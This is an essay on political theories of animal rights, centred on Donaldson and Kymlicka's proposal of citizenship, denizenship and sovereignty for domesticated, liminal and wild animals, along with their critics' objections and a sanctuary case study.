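# Political theories of animal rights as models for coexistence between unequal kinds of minds

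## What does a political theory add to the claim that animals have rights?

Animal rights theory is the part of moral philosophy concerned with what humans owe other animals for the animals' own sake. Most of it is about how individuals may be treated, especially whether anyone may kill, cage or experiment on a creature that can feel. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the independent researcher Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka added questions from political theory about which societies animals belong to, who may govern them, and whose land they live on. Broadly, they argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they share with humans, that undomesticated animals living among humans should have secure residence there, and that wild animals should govern themselves on their own territory. Their second book, *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), restates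 the theory and makes the larger claim that animals already practise politics of their own.

### The older debate

The philosophical debate over animals took its modern form in the 1970s. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, summarize it in three steps. Defenders of animal rights start from sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, which means that a creature's life can go well or badly from its own point of view. They argue that such a creature has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and can be wronged, and conclude that it has inviolable rights to life and liberty. Critics reply that rights this strong require more than sentience, usually rationality, autonomy or moral reasoning, and that only humans qualify. The defenders answer that any such threshold is arbitrary and conflicts with how human rights have developed since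 the mid-twentieth century. They argue that human rights protect the weak and vulnerable and are not, in Kymlicka and Donaldson's words, "some sort of prize" for the most rational.

The founders of the field did not all argue in terms of rights. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argued that equal interests deserve equal weight whatever the species, which allows some interests to be traded off against others. Tom Regan held that animals have rights that no benefit to others can override. Donaldson and Kymlicka share Regan's stricter view and hold that sentience alone gives an individual basic rights, which protect it against killing, confinement, torture and use as a resource.

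Christiane Bailey's 2013 review, also titled *Zoopolis*, explains how Donaldson and Kymlicka defend animal rights. The death of a young person may be a greater tragedy than the death of an old one, yet nobody may kill the old to supply the young with organs. The right to life doesn't depend on how much a life is worth, so even if a human life is richer than a cow's, that doesn't entitle humans to kill cows. Donaldson and Kymlicka also reject the idea that full moral reasoning is the normal human condition and that infants and people with cognitive disabilities are "marginal cases". The capacity for such reasoning comes and goes within every human life, so basing human rights on it would leave everybody's rights insecure.

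In practice, animal rights would mostly require humans to stop doing things. They would have to give up farming animals for meat, milk, eggs and fur, close zoos and circuses, and end hunting, trapping and invasive experiments. The older theories offer less guidance on what should happen afterwards. The usual advice, as Bailey reports it, is to look after the domesticated animals now alive, breed no more of them, and leave wild animals alone. Ruth Abbey (2013), in another review of *Zoopolis*, remarks that for domesticated animals, a policy of letting them be is closer to "letting them not be".

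### What basic rights leave open

In an interview, GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka gives his favourite illustration, an airport where a plane has just landed. Nobody may kill, torture or experiment on any of the passengers, because they are human (or, on Kymlicka's view, because they are sentient). But some are citizens coming home, while others are tourists, foreign students, migrant workers or asylum seekers. The citizens may stay for good, take a job and vote, and it is not unjust that the tourists may do none of these things. An immigration officer could not work out from a complete list of human rights which passengers belong to which group, or what the country owes to each.

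The same gap exists with animals. Dogs descend from wolves, and Kymlicka and Donaldson take the two to have the same moral status, so a theory based only on an animal's intrinsic traits must treat them alike. Yet humans took the ancestors of dogs out of the wild, bred them to depend on human care and put them to work. Because of that history, humans owe duties to dogs that they do not owe to wolves. These duties are relational, meaning that they depend on how two parties are connected, through history, dependence, shared society or shared territory. They add to basic rights and never cancel them.

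A political theory can explain what animals are owed as members of a community, which a right not to be killed does not explain. Bill and Lou were oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured a leg and Bill would not work with a new partner, the college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to take them at no cost, but the college refused, saying that two idle oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases. Animal rights advocates objected that the oxen had a right to life. Kymlicka and Donaldson agree, but they reject the further view, held by many of those advocates, that the college should never have worked the oxen at all. They argue that the college owed Bill and Lou a retirement because the oxen had formed bonds with students and handlers and contributed to a common enterprise for a decade,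 and a human with that record would have a claim to retire as a member of the community.

They also object that nobody could follow a hands-off ethic. Every felled tree, diverted stream and new road changes the lives of nearby animals, including many that no human has ever tried to use. Bailey cites a Wildlife Conservation Society estimate that humans directly influence 83 per cent of the planet. If contact is unavoidable, leaving animals alone is not an available alternative to exploiting them, so somebody has to work out fair terms for living side by side.

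Donaldson and Kymlicka also believe that the older theory failed politically partly because it was too narrow, since most people's moral life consists of ties to particular others. Abbey finds many of their proposals attractive but cannot see why a public that resists the idea of animals with rights would warm to the idea of animals as fellow citizens. More than a decade later, no state has adopted the scheme. This doesn't count against the theory's truth, but it weakens the suggestion that presenting animal rights in political terms would win the public support that moral arguments had not.

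### Where the model comes from

Kymlicka made his name with a theory about human minorities. He recalls in an interview with Marshall, in *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, that liberal philosophers in the 1980s mostly took citizenship by definition to mean the same status and rights for everyone in a state. Canada was then close to breaking apart over the special claims of Quebec and of Indigenous peoples. Kymlicka, like the philosopher Charles Taylor, argued that equal treatment can require different statuses. A national minority such as the Québécois may need self-governing powers to survive as a people. Indigenous peoples have claims that come from having governed themselves before the settlers arrived. Immigrants have usually joined an existing society and need fair terms of integration into it. Members of all these groups have the same human rights, but each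 group has a different relationship to the state.

*Zoopolis* applies this "group-differentiated" scheme to animals. For domesticated animals, the closest human parallel is a caste that a society has brought in to serve it. Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that justice for freed slaves meant full membership in the society that had enslaved them, not shipping them or their descendants to Africa. For wild animals, the parallel is colonised peoples. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) recall that European colonisers of the Americas often justified colonisation by claiming that all people had a right to roam and settle the whole earth. Such a principle gives some weight to the interests of the people already living there, but without a prior right to their own place, they lose whenever the newcomers are stronger or more numerous.

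Such parallels can mislead, because freed slaves could say what they wanted and bargain over it, whereas humans have to infer what a cow wants from her behavior. Abbey also worries that fitting animals into categories humans devised for one another might be the height of the human chauvinism that Donaldson and Kymlicka hope to purge from moral theory. That worry has force against anyone who expects the human categories to fit exactly, but less against the narrower purpose the parallels mostly serve, which is to show that people who accept relational duties among humans have no ready excuse for ignoring them elsewhere.

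### The "political turn"

Milligan's *The Political Turn in Animal Rights* places Donaldson and Kymlicka in a wider "political turn" along with the political theorists Robert Garner, Alasdair Cochrane and Siobhan O'Sullivan. Cochrane's *Justice, democracy, and the political turn in animal ethics* (2025) traces the start of this turn to Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), in which she argued that humans owe animals justice and not only moral concern. Kymlicka says the same book drew him and Donaldson to the topic.

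Some members of the political turn have played down its novelty. Cochrane, Garner and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Animal ethics and the political*, found that leading theorists in the field dispute some of the commitments they supposedly share, and that accounts of its originality can exaggerate. Cochrane (2013) had already objected in *Cosmozoopolis* that Singer and Regan were political thinkers too, because they used political concepts and wanted the state to enforce their conclusions. On this reading, *Zoopolis* added a particular position within political theory, one that gives great weight to group membership. Cochrane rejects that position and holds that an animal's rights should follow from its own capacities and interests, wherever it lives. This seems the right place to locate the disagreement, and Donaldson and Kymlicka, in their reply, also treat the distinction between universal rights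 and membership rights as central.

### Two axes and three groups

If relationships matter, the theory needs a way to sort them. In *Political Animals*, an essay introducing the 2025 book, Donaldson and Kymlicka use two axes. Social entanglement is how much animals and humans take part in a shared scheme of cooperation, with common activities, communication and mutual expectations. Geographic entanglement is how much they live in the same places.

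Domesticated animals, which humans have bred over generations to live with or work for them, are close to humans both socially and geographically. A dog, for example, shares a household and its routines. Liminal animals are undomesticated animals that live in or near human settlements but are not part of human society. City coyotes use the same streets and parks as people but keep out of their way. Many liminal animals have become active at night to avoid people, though their wild relatives are active by day. Wild animals, such as the Spanish hogfish on the barrier reef of Belize, live apart from humans both socially and geographically. The matching statuses are citizenship for domesticated animals, denizenship (secure residence with fewer mutual rights and duties) for liminal animals, and self-government, which *Zoopolis* called sovereignty, for wild animals.

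The two axes allow a fourth combination, a shared society without a shared place, but no group of animals fits it, presumably because cooperation between humans and animals depends so heavily on physical closeness. The scheme sorts animals by their present relationships with humans rather than by ancestry, so pigeons count as liminal although they come from a species that humans once domesticated. Kymlicka concedes many grey areas. Even so, Bauböck, a critic of the larger theory, calls the three-way distinction very helpful and builds on it in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*

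### Moral status and political status

Political status means being a member or agent of a political community, in addition to having interests that count. Kymlicka told Marshall that the campaign to include animals in the moral circle has made considerable progress, at least in public attitudes, since most people now agree that what happens to animals matters. Yet no country counts animals among "the people" in whose name it governs. Kymlicka sees this exclusion as the root of their continuing exploitation, because it leaves no mechanism for their interests to shape public policy.

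Many countries have animal welfare laws, but these depend on the goodwill of human voters, who can withdraw the protection when it becomes expensive. A group of humans without the vote would not consider itself secure on those terms. The difference between having interests considered and having political rights is clearest over land. If a government merely weighs everyone's interests before it opens a reef to development, the interests of the hogfish living there count but will probably be outweighed. If the reef is their territory, the government has no right to make that decision. Moral and political status also have different grounds. Whether an animal likes human company matters a great deal to whether it belongs in a human society, but not to whether humans can wrong it.

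A government could grant all of this and still leave every decision to humans. It might appoint guardians, give them seats on councils and instruct them to speak for cows. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this kind of arrangement wardship and think it falls short. In conversation with Meijer in *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson objects that it divides the world into rulers and ruled according to cognitive ability, and that the rulers have appointed themselves. Politics on behalf of animals treats them as recipients of good decisions, while politics by animals would let their own choices shape the rules, whether within their own groups or together with humans.

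Whether animals are capable of politics is partly a question of evidence. Donaldson and Kymlicka's most striking example is a troop of olive baboons that Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share studied. The troop had a harsh dominance hierarchy until tuberculosis killed its high-ranking males. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant. Young males who joined from outside learned to behave the same way, and the tolerance continued after all the original survivors were gone. This is only one troop, and the change began by accident. Donaldson claims that the baboons experienced a different order, preferred it and kept it going through their own conduct. Nobody supposes that they debated it, so people who reserve the word "politics" for deliberate attempts to change institutions would call it something else. Bauböck accepts that animals are political beings and asks how human politics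 should relate to theirs.

### The question reversed

Humans are the stronger party in all of this. If superior minds came to exist, meaning minds that reason and plan far better than humans do, could humans be to them what animals now are to humans, and if so, on what terms? The word "superior" here implies nothing about moral worth. If rights are not based on intelligence, such a mind would not gain a higher moral status than humans by being more intelligent, and on the sentience view it would have moral status of its own only if it could feel.

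## How can animals be citizens if they cannot reason about politics?

Citizenship for domesticated animals is the most ambitious part of Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory. They accept that a dog may never understand what a country is, and that it will never vote, read a law or follow a debate. But they think citizenship rests on a history of living together under common rules, and that it demands less reasoning from each citizen than political philosophers have usually supposed.

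### The argument from domestication

Donaldson and Kymlicka list three factual premises in a draft of their paper *Unruly Beasts*, which the law blog post *Citizenship* (2014) reproduces in part. First, domesticated animals are already members of human political communities in practice, because they live there and humans govern them. Second, domestication has made them dependent on human care and left them no immediate option of living apart from humans. Third, they form a dominated class within these communities, and the political order ignores their interests.

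Getting from these facts to citizenship requires the moral premise that a society owes full membership to a group it has brought in as a subordinate caste and left with nowhere else to go. Kymlicka and Donaldson base this premise on the parallel with freed slaves. They also argue that citizenship is feasible only among those who can trust one another, communicate and cooperate at close quarters, which nobody could do with spitting cobras, blue whales or Bengal tigers. Domestication only works with animals that can do these things with humans, and it has often strengthened the ability over time.

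The most important of these premises is that humans bred domesticated animals into dependence. City rats also live among humans and under human rule, and humans treat them worse than dogs, yet Donaldson and Kymlicka do not propose to make rats citizens. Dependence is a matter of degree, since many domesticated animals have escaped and formed feral populations. In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026) therefore hold that domesticated animals have a right to shape the common rules, and to a fair share of the benefits, "unless and until they choose to exit". Humans would have to give them safe ways to try living more independently. Donaldson and Kymlicka expect that most horses would then spend more time with other horses and less with people, while many dogs would look for more human company. They rule out forced exit, such as the Dutch experiment in rewilding Heck cattle.

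### The case for breeding no more of them

In animal ethics, "abolitionism" can mean ending animals' legal status as property, and Bailey counts *Zoopolis* as abolitionist in this sense. In a stronger sense, which the legal scholar Gary Francione defends, it also means breeding no more domesticated animals, as the older theories advise. Humans have made these animals dependent on them for food, shelter and protection. The animals remain at their owner's mercy, however kind the owner is, so these abolitionists conclude that no reform can make the relationship just and that the breeding should stop.

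In *Political Animals?*, a largely critical review of *Zoopolis*, Antoine Grandjean (2014) sets out the book's reply to abolitionists. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that sterilizing every domesticated animal would be a vast new interference with the victims of the original injustice. Abolitionists also assume that dependence takes away an animal's dignity and that animals naturally have nothing to do with humans. Donaldson and Kymlicka deny both, and point out that all humans depend on others to varying degrees.

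Abolitionists have a better case where breeding has damaged the animals themselves. Some chickens bred for meat grow so fast that their legs fail, which has no close parallel in the history of human slavery. Donaldson and Kymlicka could accept much of what abolitionists want for such breeds, because their theory allows an animal's right to reproduce to be limited for the sake of its offspring. The case for the extinction of healthy goats or dogs that get on well with people depends on the view that dependence is itself an injury, which few people would accept about disabled humans.

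### Three capacities, with help

Donaldson and Kymlicka agree with most political philosophers that a citizen must be able to have and communicate a good of one's own, comply with social norms, and take part in shaping them. Philosophers have mostly understood all three capacities as exercises of reason. John Rawls, for instance, wanted citizens to be able to explain the principles and policies they vote for. Donaldson and Kymlicka object that requiring reason would exclude young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities or dementia. They make the same objection to a reasoning test for basic rights.

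Kymlicka and Donaldson's alternative is dependent agency, an idea from disability theory that they take from Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers. It means acting on one's own preferences with the help of trusted others who interpret and support them. Someone who cannot speak may show which people, foods and routines she likes through expressions, gestures and sounds. A carer who knows her well learns to read these signs, puts them into words when a decision requires it, and checks that reading against her later reactions. Kymlicka and Donaldson note that the United Nations conventions on the rights of children (1989) and of people with disabilities (2006) treat both groups as participants in society as well as recipients of care.

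With animals, the first capacity is the easiest to establish. Researchers in Budapest found that people can tell apart dog barks recorded in different situations, and people who live with dogs know that their dogs have preferences about walks. Humans can also find out what animals want by offering them choices. Kymlicka and Donaldson would first ask whether a pig wants any relationship with humans and, if so, what kind. They complain that animal welfare scientists have mostly asked narrower questions, such as whether pigs fattened for slaughter have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in pens or in stalls.

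For the second capacity, Kymlicka and Donaldson cite evidence that domesticated animals adjust their conduct to those around them. Dogs in city parks learn not to lunge at joggers, pester strangers or steal picnics, which takes self-restraint. In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish norms from instincts by whether animals ever break them. A pattern of behavior that every member of a group always follows is a biological regularity. A dog that plays too roughly has broken a norm, and it makes amends so that the game can go on.

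Kymlicka and Donaldson add that humans also follow most norms out of habit. Hardly anyone needs to weigh arguments to refrain from experimenting on orphans, because the thought never occurs to them. They concede that a society needs reflection when its habits are unjust, as with slavery in the nineteenth-century United States, but deny that every citizen must be capable of it. This seems right, but other citizens would always have to argue on cows' behalf that a rule is unfair to them and should be repealed, because a cow can only resist the rule or get round it.

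Participation is the hardest of the three to supply. In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka suggested that dogs influence politics simply by being present in public, where they prompt people to deliberate about them. In *Of Animals, Robots and Men*, Marx and Tiefensee (2015) answer that polluted air also prompts deliberation about environmental policy, and nobody calls air a political agent. This is a decisive objection to the argument from presence. Donaldson gave a better account in her conversation with Meijer. She said her critics assume that political agency requires a conscious intention to change political relationships or institutions. She prefers the political theorist Sharon Krause's definition of agency as "the affirmation of one's subjective existence through concrete action in the world". This definition excludes air, which has no subjective existence, but it includes a dog digging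 up a flower bed. The digging counts as participation only if somebody is ready to take it as a reason to change the arrangements.

People who interpret what animals want have a great deal of power over them. When Green Mountain College refused to let the oxen Bill and Lou retire to a sanctuary, it said that the move would distress them and that they would be better off dead. Kymlicka and Donaldson call this a self-interested projection and admit that humans have barely begun to build the practices that would prevent it. Carers can also misread or exploit disabled people, but they do not normally stand to gain from killing them.

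### What would change in practice

Citizenship would give domesticated animals a right to stay where they live and to use public space, as far as they can without harming others. Today's cities mostly keep them out. Humans would have to teach them the rules of shared spaces without using violence, as they do with children. Criminal law would cover harm to animals as it covers harm to humans.

Animals would also have a claim on public services. During Hurricane Katrina, the authorities told New Orleans residents to evacuate without their companion animals, and many refused to go. New federal legislation then required emergency services to be trained and equipped to rescue companion animals, but not animals on farms or in laboratories. Citizenship would remove that distinction and add protection from predators and a right to medical care. A small British party, Animals Count, proposed a national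 health service for companion animals in 2010.

Animals could still work, but on different terms. Kymlicka and Donaldson think that sheep could graze around solar panels and dogs could bring back sheep that wander into danger, provided that the work suits the animals' inclinations and comes with safe conditions, disability benefits and retirement. They worry about excluding animals from work altogether, since many social animals seem to enjoy being skilled and useful.

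Basic rights already rule out killing animals for meat, and humans could use other animal products only if the animal could still have full membership and a good life of its own. Wool might be acceptable, because many breeds of sheep now need shearing anyway. Commercial milk almost certainly would not be, since a dairy cow gives milk only after bearing a calf, and farmers usually take the calf away. The rules would also apply to what pets eat. Grandjean quotes *Zoopolis* as denying that dogs and cats have any right to food that involves killing other animals.

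Animals would have a right to reproduce, limited by their responsibilities to their young and to other citizens. Local and national institutions would have to represent their interests. None of this involves giving animals the vote, and it leaves open whether they could be political equals, as Bauböck thinks citizens are entitled to be.

### The agora

Even if cows have a representative in a national assembly, a human still decides what the cows want. In *Animal Agora* (2020), Donaldson argued that justice requires domesticated animals to take part in shaping the shared world themselves. She described two ways to achieve this. Humans could pay more attention to animals in the places and roles the animals already occupy, or could free them to enter public commons where citizens of all species would have unplanned encounters.

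The 2025 book develops this into a politics of the "agora", named after the public square of an ancient Greek city. In their summary of the book, Donaldson and Kymlicka explain that animals do politics through physical encounters and immediate responses, so they can share power with humans only where both meet face to face, repeatedly and at a suitable pace. Participants would try an arrangement, see how the others react and adjust it. Donaldson and Kymlicka would keep national politics, but local encounters would be "the real heart of politics" and larger institutions would do what only they can do.

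Donaldson and Kymlicka's main example is a kind of sanctuary for formerly farmed animals where humans try to let the animals decide how to live. The humans provide varied land and buildings, introduce newcomers carefully, watch how the animals use the space, and respond, for example by enlarging a pond or planting more trees. Donaldson and Kymlicka think such places can "prefigure" the wider society that humans and domesticated animals might share.

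*Animal Agency in Community* (Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, 2020) describes a study of VINE, a sanctuary on 100 acres of hills in Vermont. When eight researchers visited for four days in April 2018, more than 600 animals of about 18 species lived there, along with three humans. The researchers helped with chores, took notes, photographs and videos, and talked to the people who worked there. They had guiding questions but no hypothesis to test.

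They saw animals make choices that changed how the place ran. Cows that wanted to move between the semi-feral herd on the upper pasture and the mixed community below stood at a gate until somebody opened it. Two chickens that had recovered from illness refused to leave the infirmary and made it their home. One cow in poor health kept showing that she wanted to join the upper herd, and the staff let her go, although the ground there was rougher than they usually advise for frail animals. When birds objected to being caught in the open for their daily health check, the staff began checking them as they left the coop.

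Blattner and colleagues also found what they took to be shared norms. The cows took care not to trample the chickens, ducks and turkeys at their feet, even in the excitement when a supermarket's unsold fruit and vegetables arrived twice a week. New cows and sheep learned from the residents, and from human reminders, not to run in the barn. Thirty-five hens from a laboratory had only ever drunk from bottles, and the researchers watched them learn from the resident birds to use a basin. According to the staff, the roosters once became so numerous that bullying spread among them. The mood changed almost overnight when the sanctuary took in 90 hens, partly because the hens favoured the less violent males.

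Humans still made many of the decisions. They kept up the fences and gave medical treatment that the animals resisted. A rooster named Baldy tried hard to stay out of the coop at night, but the staff shut him in because he did not watch for predators. Some pigeons and doves clearly disliked their aviaries. Blattner and colleagues blame part of this on the surrounding society, where an animal that strays may be impounded or killed. The staff let some of the birds hatch and raise young. Most males arrived already partly or fully neutered, and the staff sterilized others only as a last resort, when their constant mounting endangered other animals. Sterilizing any residents is still awkward for a model of animal citizenship, and Blattner and colleagues treat it as an unsolved problem of justice.

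The researchers call their analysis preliminary and somewhat speculative, and disclose that two of them had given money to VINE. One also co-wrote the theory under study. Many of the best stories came from staff, and four days is a short time for judging whether calm behavior reflects a norm or just a quiet week. The study still makes it credible that animals of very different kinds can live together fairly peacefully, and that attentive humans can let animals' choices change a routine.

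The example of VINE gives little reason to expect the same of a town, let alone a country. The humans at VINE had chosen to live there and did not want the animals' meat, milk or labour. Most townspeople have made no such choice, cannot know each animal individually, and have other plans for the land. The sanctuary also did not have to support itself from what its members produced. A contributor to the online debate on the 2025 book doubts that the conditions for an agora between species currently exist, given how little all the opposition to factory farming has achieved. Donaldson replied to Meijer that people find it hard to think their way into new relationships and need to experience them, so they should start with small "experiments in living". That is a good reason to run more sanctuaries, but it does not explain how the preferences a cow shows at a gate could influence a national budget.

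### Whether animals can owe anything

Citizens have responsibilities as well as rights, and Kymlicka and Donaldson assign two to animals. The duty of civility means not burdening others unduly, and the duty of contribution means adding something to the common life in line with one's own interests. Marx and Tiefensee think the theory fails here. They agree that animals have rights and can follow rules, such as not jumping up on a frail grandfather. But they argue that only moral agents, who can evaluate reasons for acting and control their conduct accordingly, can have duties. A person has no duty to keep their leg still during a spasm, because nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. Similarly, a cat cannot grasp that a mouse has a right to live, so it cannot be obliged to respect that right.

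They also argue that ascribing duties to animals wrongs the animals. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who observed in 1962 that resentment is a response to another's ill will. When someone cannot understand what others expect of them, people suspend resentment and think instead about care, treatment or training. A dog shows neither contempt for squirrels' rights when it chases them nor respect for those rights when it has been trained to leave them alone. Blaming or punishing the dog would make it suffer for failing to meet an unfair expectation.

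Donaldson and Kymlicka can reply that a responsibility sets a standard that a member has to learn in order to live with others, and also allows others to blame the member for falling short, but that they need only the standard. They accept that animals may lack what moral or legal culpability requires, and they want animals to be socialized. Nursery teachers likewise train two-year-olds not to bite without thinking them wicked when they do. Marx and Tiefensee would say that the duties then belong to the teachers, and they notice that *Zoopolis* tends to shift from what cats owe mice to what humans owe both. They seem to be right about the meaning of "duty". But this rules out animal citizenship only if every citizen must bear duties, and Marx and Tiefensee do not believe that, since they count young children as citizens, though not as full ones.

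Grandjean believes that citizenship and responsibility are inseparable. He objects to animal citizenship because animals are innocent, in that they cannot answer for what they do, and not because of their intelligence. Giving them obligations, he argues, would do violence to creatures that can never honour them, and he asks whether Donaldson and Kymlicka mean to criminalize cats that take blackbirds from the nest. But he thinks that giving animals citizenship without obligations would destroy the idea of citizenship.

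Grandjean allows that the capacity for responsibility may be only potential, which covers infants but not people with profound lifelong disabilities. Yet these people are citizens of every modern democracy, and their inclusion has not made citizenship meaningless. His point holds better for the citizen body as a whole. A state could not survive if none of its citizens could take responsibility for anything, but a mixed society of humans and animals would have millions of members who could.

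Other critics worry about the effects of training animals to follow social norms. Some animal advocates expect humans to enforce the duties of civility and contribution strictly while finding excuses to neglect the corresponding rights. The political theorist Emma Planinc worries instead that unruly animals would weaken the self-restraint on which democracy depends. Donaldson and Kymlicka observe that both sides assume humans impose the norms and animals can only obey or disobey them. They consider socialization fair when the norms allow all members to flourish and animals have helped to shape them. Present practice meets neither condition, since people punish dogs for trivial nuisances and hardly notice the burdens they place on dogs.

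### Whether citizenship adds anything

If children can be citizens without duties, Marx and Tiefensee need another reason to exclude animals. They argue that a political community exists to provide public goods that individuals could not secure alone. They imagine a lone man who keeps a dog in a lawless world where everyone fights for themselves. The man's interests suffer badly from the lack of public cooperation, but they say the dog's do not as long as he looks after it, and that any harm reaches the dog only through him. They conclude that a dog may belong to a family but has no stake in the state. They think children, by contrast, would be worse off without public cooperation.

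The comparison with children is hard to sustain. Much of the harm a lawless world would do to a baby would also come through its parents. The example also depends on the pet having a devoted owner. A dairy cow has no such owner to shield her from the public rules on farming, zoning and stray animals that largely determine how she lives and whether anyone may kill her. Blattner and colleagues found that such laws limited what even a willing sanctuary could offer.

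Edmundson, in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, accepts that humans owe domesticated animals a great deal but asks why they owe them citizenship. Suppose a cooperative, law-abiding Bostonian has lived in London for many years and has many British friends. Edmundson argues that this gives her no moral right to become British, and asks why a Boston terrier's case should be different. He objects that Donaldson and Kymlicka never state the general conditions under which a state may refuse citizenship to residents, so they have no principle from which to derive the terrier's claim.

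The argument from domestication gives at least part of an answer. The Bostonian moved by choice, can go home, and is already a citizen somewhere. The terrier is more like someone who was born in London to people the British had brought there by force, and who has no other country to return to. Most people would think she had a right to belong. Still, Edmundson is right that ties to a particular state mean little to a dog. Marx and Tiefensee similarly ask how the interests of an English dog in Germany differ from those of a German dog, and it is hard to think of many differences.

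Edmundson also argues that duties to animals can be justified without making them citizens. If humans wronged animals by breeding them into dependence, humans owe them a remedy whether or not they are citizens. Other duties follow from simpler relationships, since pets are family members and livestock are often co-workers. And if human trustees will look after animals' interests in politics anyway, the law can appoint trustees for non-citizens too.

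Kymlicka's *Membership Rights for Animals* (2022) offers a basis for a reply. He argues that social membership matters in addition to moral status, and he wants it to challenge "human use typologies", the practice of governing domesticated animals according to how humans use them. Compensation could leave those uses unchanged. A farmer might give a herd of pigs the straw, space and veterinary care they are owed and still decide what purpose they serve. A member of a society also has a say in that purpose. Comparing animals to co-workers or family pets does not secure this say, because an employer sets the purpose of the work and a pet keeps its place only while the family wants it.

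The objection about trustees is harder to answer. Meijer mentions that the 2025 book discusses microboards, which come from disability services and consist of a few people who know an individual well and meet regularly to support that individual's decisions. Such a board would know a cow better than a ministry could, but its members would still be human. If they made every decision themselves, Edmundson would be right that citizenship gave the cow nothing a good trustee could not. The proposal differs from trusteeship only to the extent that animals' own choices change what happens, as when a cow at VINE stands at the gate and somebody comes to open it.

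## Can wild animals be sovereign, and when may humans intervene among them?

Most wild animals keep away from people, so a place in human society would do little for them. Donaldson and Kymlicka instead propose sovereignty, which would forbid outsiders to rule or displace them. This is easier to accept as a defence against hunters, loggers and road builders than against outsiders who mean well, because many of the animals in a forest eat one another and most of their young die.

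### A remedy for colonisation

In the second part of his GBS Schweiz interview, *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka describes rights as ways of addressing injustices. He therefore looks first at what humans do to wild animals and then asks which right would stop it. Humans treat wild animals' land as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to nobody, and settle or pollute it without giving reasons. Displaced animals move onto land where others already live, which causes further conflicts. Colonised peoples suffered a similar series of injustices. The usual remedy for them is to recognise their right to their own territory and to autonomy there, and Kymlicka proposes the same for animals.

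Donaldson and Kymlicka define sovereignty by its purpose, which is to protect an interest in keeping a way of life tied to a particular place. It guards against conquest, colonisation, displacement and alien rule. They include alien rule because colonisers also harmed people by governing them without their consent, often in the name of their welfare. Animals are often tied more tightly to a place than humans are. For example, a swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan gains nothing from a right to roam the earth if people plough up that prairie.

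Critics question who the sovereign would be. In *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, Horta (2013) defines a community as a group whose members have some cohesion, common aims and mutual support, and argues that predators and prey no more form one than warring armies do. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that sovereignty does not depend on getting along, since many human states contain groups that barely tolerate one another. They base it instead on the inhabitants' need for the same territory and the threat they all face to it. They would therefore assign sovereignty to whole regions with many species, such as watersheds, mountain ranges and coral reefs. The animals there depend on one another even when they fight. Vultures and hyenas, for example, clear away carcasses that would spread disease, and elephants open paths through vegetation that many other animals use.

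Cochrane adds that wild animals neither know nor respect borders. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that the animals' movements are regular enough for humans to draw borders around them. Wildebeest follow the same routes every year, and flying squirrels need enough neighbours to keep warm in a shared nest, which sets a minimum size for their habitat.

These arguments make a good case against invading wild animals' territory, but a weaker case that the animals govern anything. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that an interest in self-determination, in running one's own life and taking one's own risks, is more plausible for social animals that raise a few young with care than for other animals. Sovereignty is meant to protect wild animals from both habitat destruction and human management, and the case for the first protection is stronger. Any sentient creature has a reason to want its home preserved,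 but whether it also has a reason to refuse competent management depends much more on what kind of creature it is.

### Neither stewardship nor leaving animals alone

*Where politics fails*, Donaldson's essay for the RSPCA, contrasts two traditions of animal protection. One defends individual animals as sentient beings. The other, conservation, protects species and ecosystems, and so protects some animals indirectly. Stewardship belongs to the conservation tradition. A good steward of a forest may still cull its deer to save its saplings, or allow a mine where the ecosystem can absorb the damage. The deer's basic rights would rule out the cull, and sovereignty would rule out the mine, just as it would rule out developing the hogfish's reef.

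Sovereignty also differs from leaving wild animals alone. Kymlicka says in the interview that "let them be" is an understandable reaction to how badly humans have treated animals, but implausible as a general theory. He argues that rejecting every duty to help animals would be speciesist unless one also rejected every duty to help humans.

Donaldson and Kymlicka would stop all further building, road construction and resource extraction in wild territory, and end the pollution and climate damage that cross into it. They would let the human population grow only as far as existing settlements can sustain it. Humans would also have to compensate wild animals for harm, run refuges for the huge numbers that roads and buildings injure, and give wild animals political representation when human decisions affect them.

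Horta replies that humans will not respect wild animals' sovereignty, because roads, cities and mines will keep expanding. He therefore thinks sovereignty is no more realistic than his own proposal to reduce suffering in nature on a large scale. He is probably right about the politics. But leaving a road unbuilt requires no new knowledge, whereas nobody yet knows how to relieve hunger across an ecosystem without doing damage elsewhere.

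### Withdrawal, corridors and diplomacy

The 2025 book keeps this structure but covers institutions in more detail. In their summary of it, Donaldson and Kymlicka list places still remote from human settlement, including alpine peaks, harsh deserts, the Arctic, the boreal forests and the oceans. States have absorbed many of these places into their territory or declared them a global commons for humans. Donaldson and Kymlicka want humans to give up their territorial claims to many of them and leave the animals there to govern themselves. They also want humans to enlarge and connect these areas, partly as restitution for past and continuing injustice.

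Connected habitat matters because many animals have to move. In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka describe a spur of rocky land that links Algonquin Park in Ontario with the Adirondack mountains in New York. Moose and wolves travel along it, millions of migrating birds stop there, and climate ecologists see it as one of the best routes in eastern North America for animals that will have to shift their ranges north. Canada's busiest transport corridor cuts across it, and the Canadian government plans to add a high-speed railway. Donaldson and Kymlicka complain that no political body has the power to make the railway leave animals a way through. The human and animal communities along the route can manage their own affairs, but they cannot stop a larger state from sacrificing them for a supposedly greater good.

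Donaldson and Kymlicka describe relations with self-governing wild animals as a kind of international diplomacy or "treaty federalism". They find partial models in protected wilderness within federal states, dependencies and microstates, Indigenous-run conservation areas, and New Zealand's agreement over Te Urewera, which treats a forested region as owning itself. Bauböck thinks their models of interspecies diplomacy could lead to international treaties.

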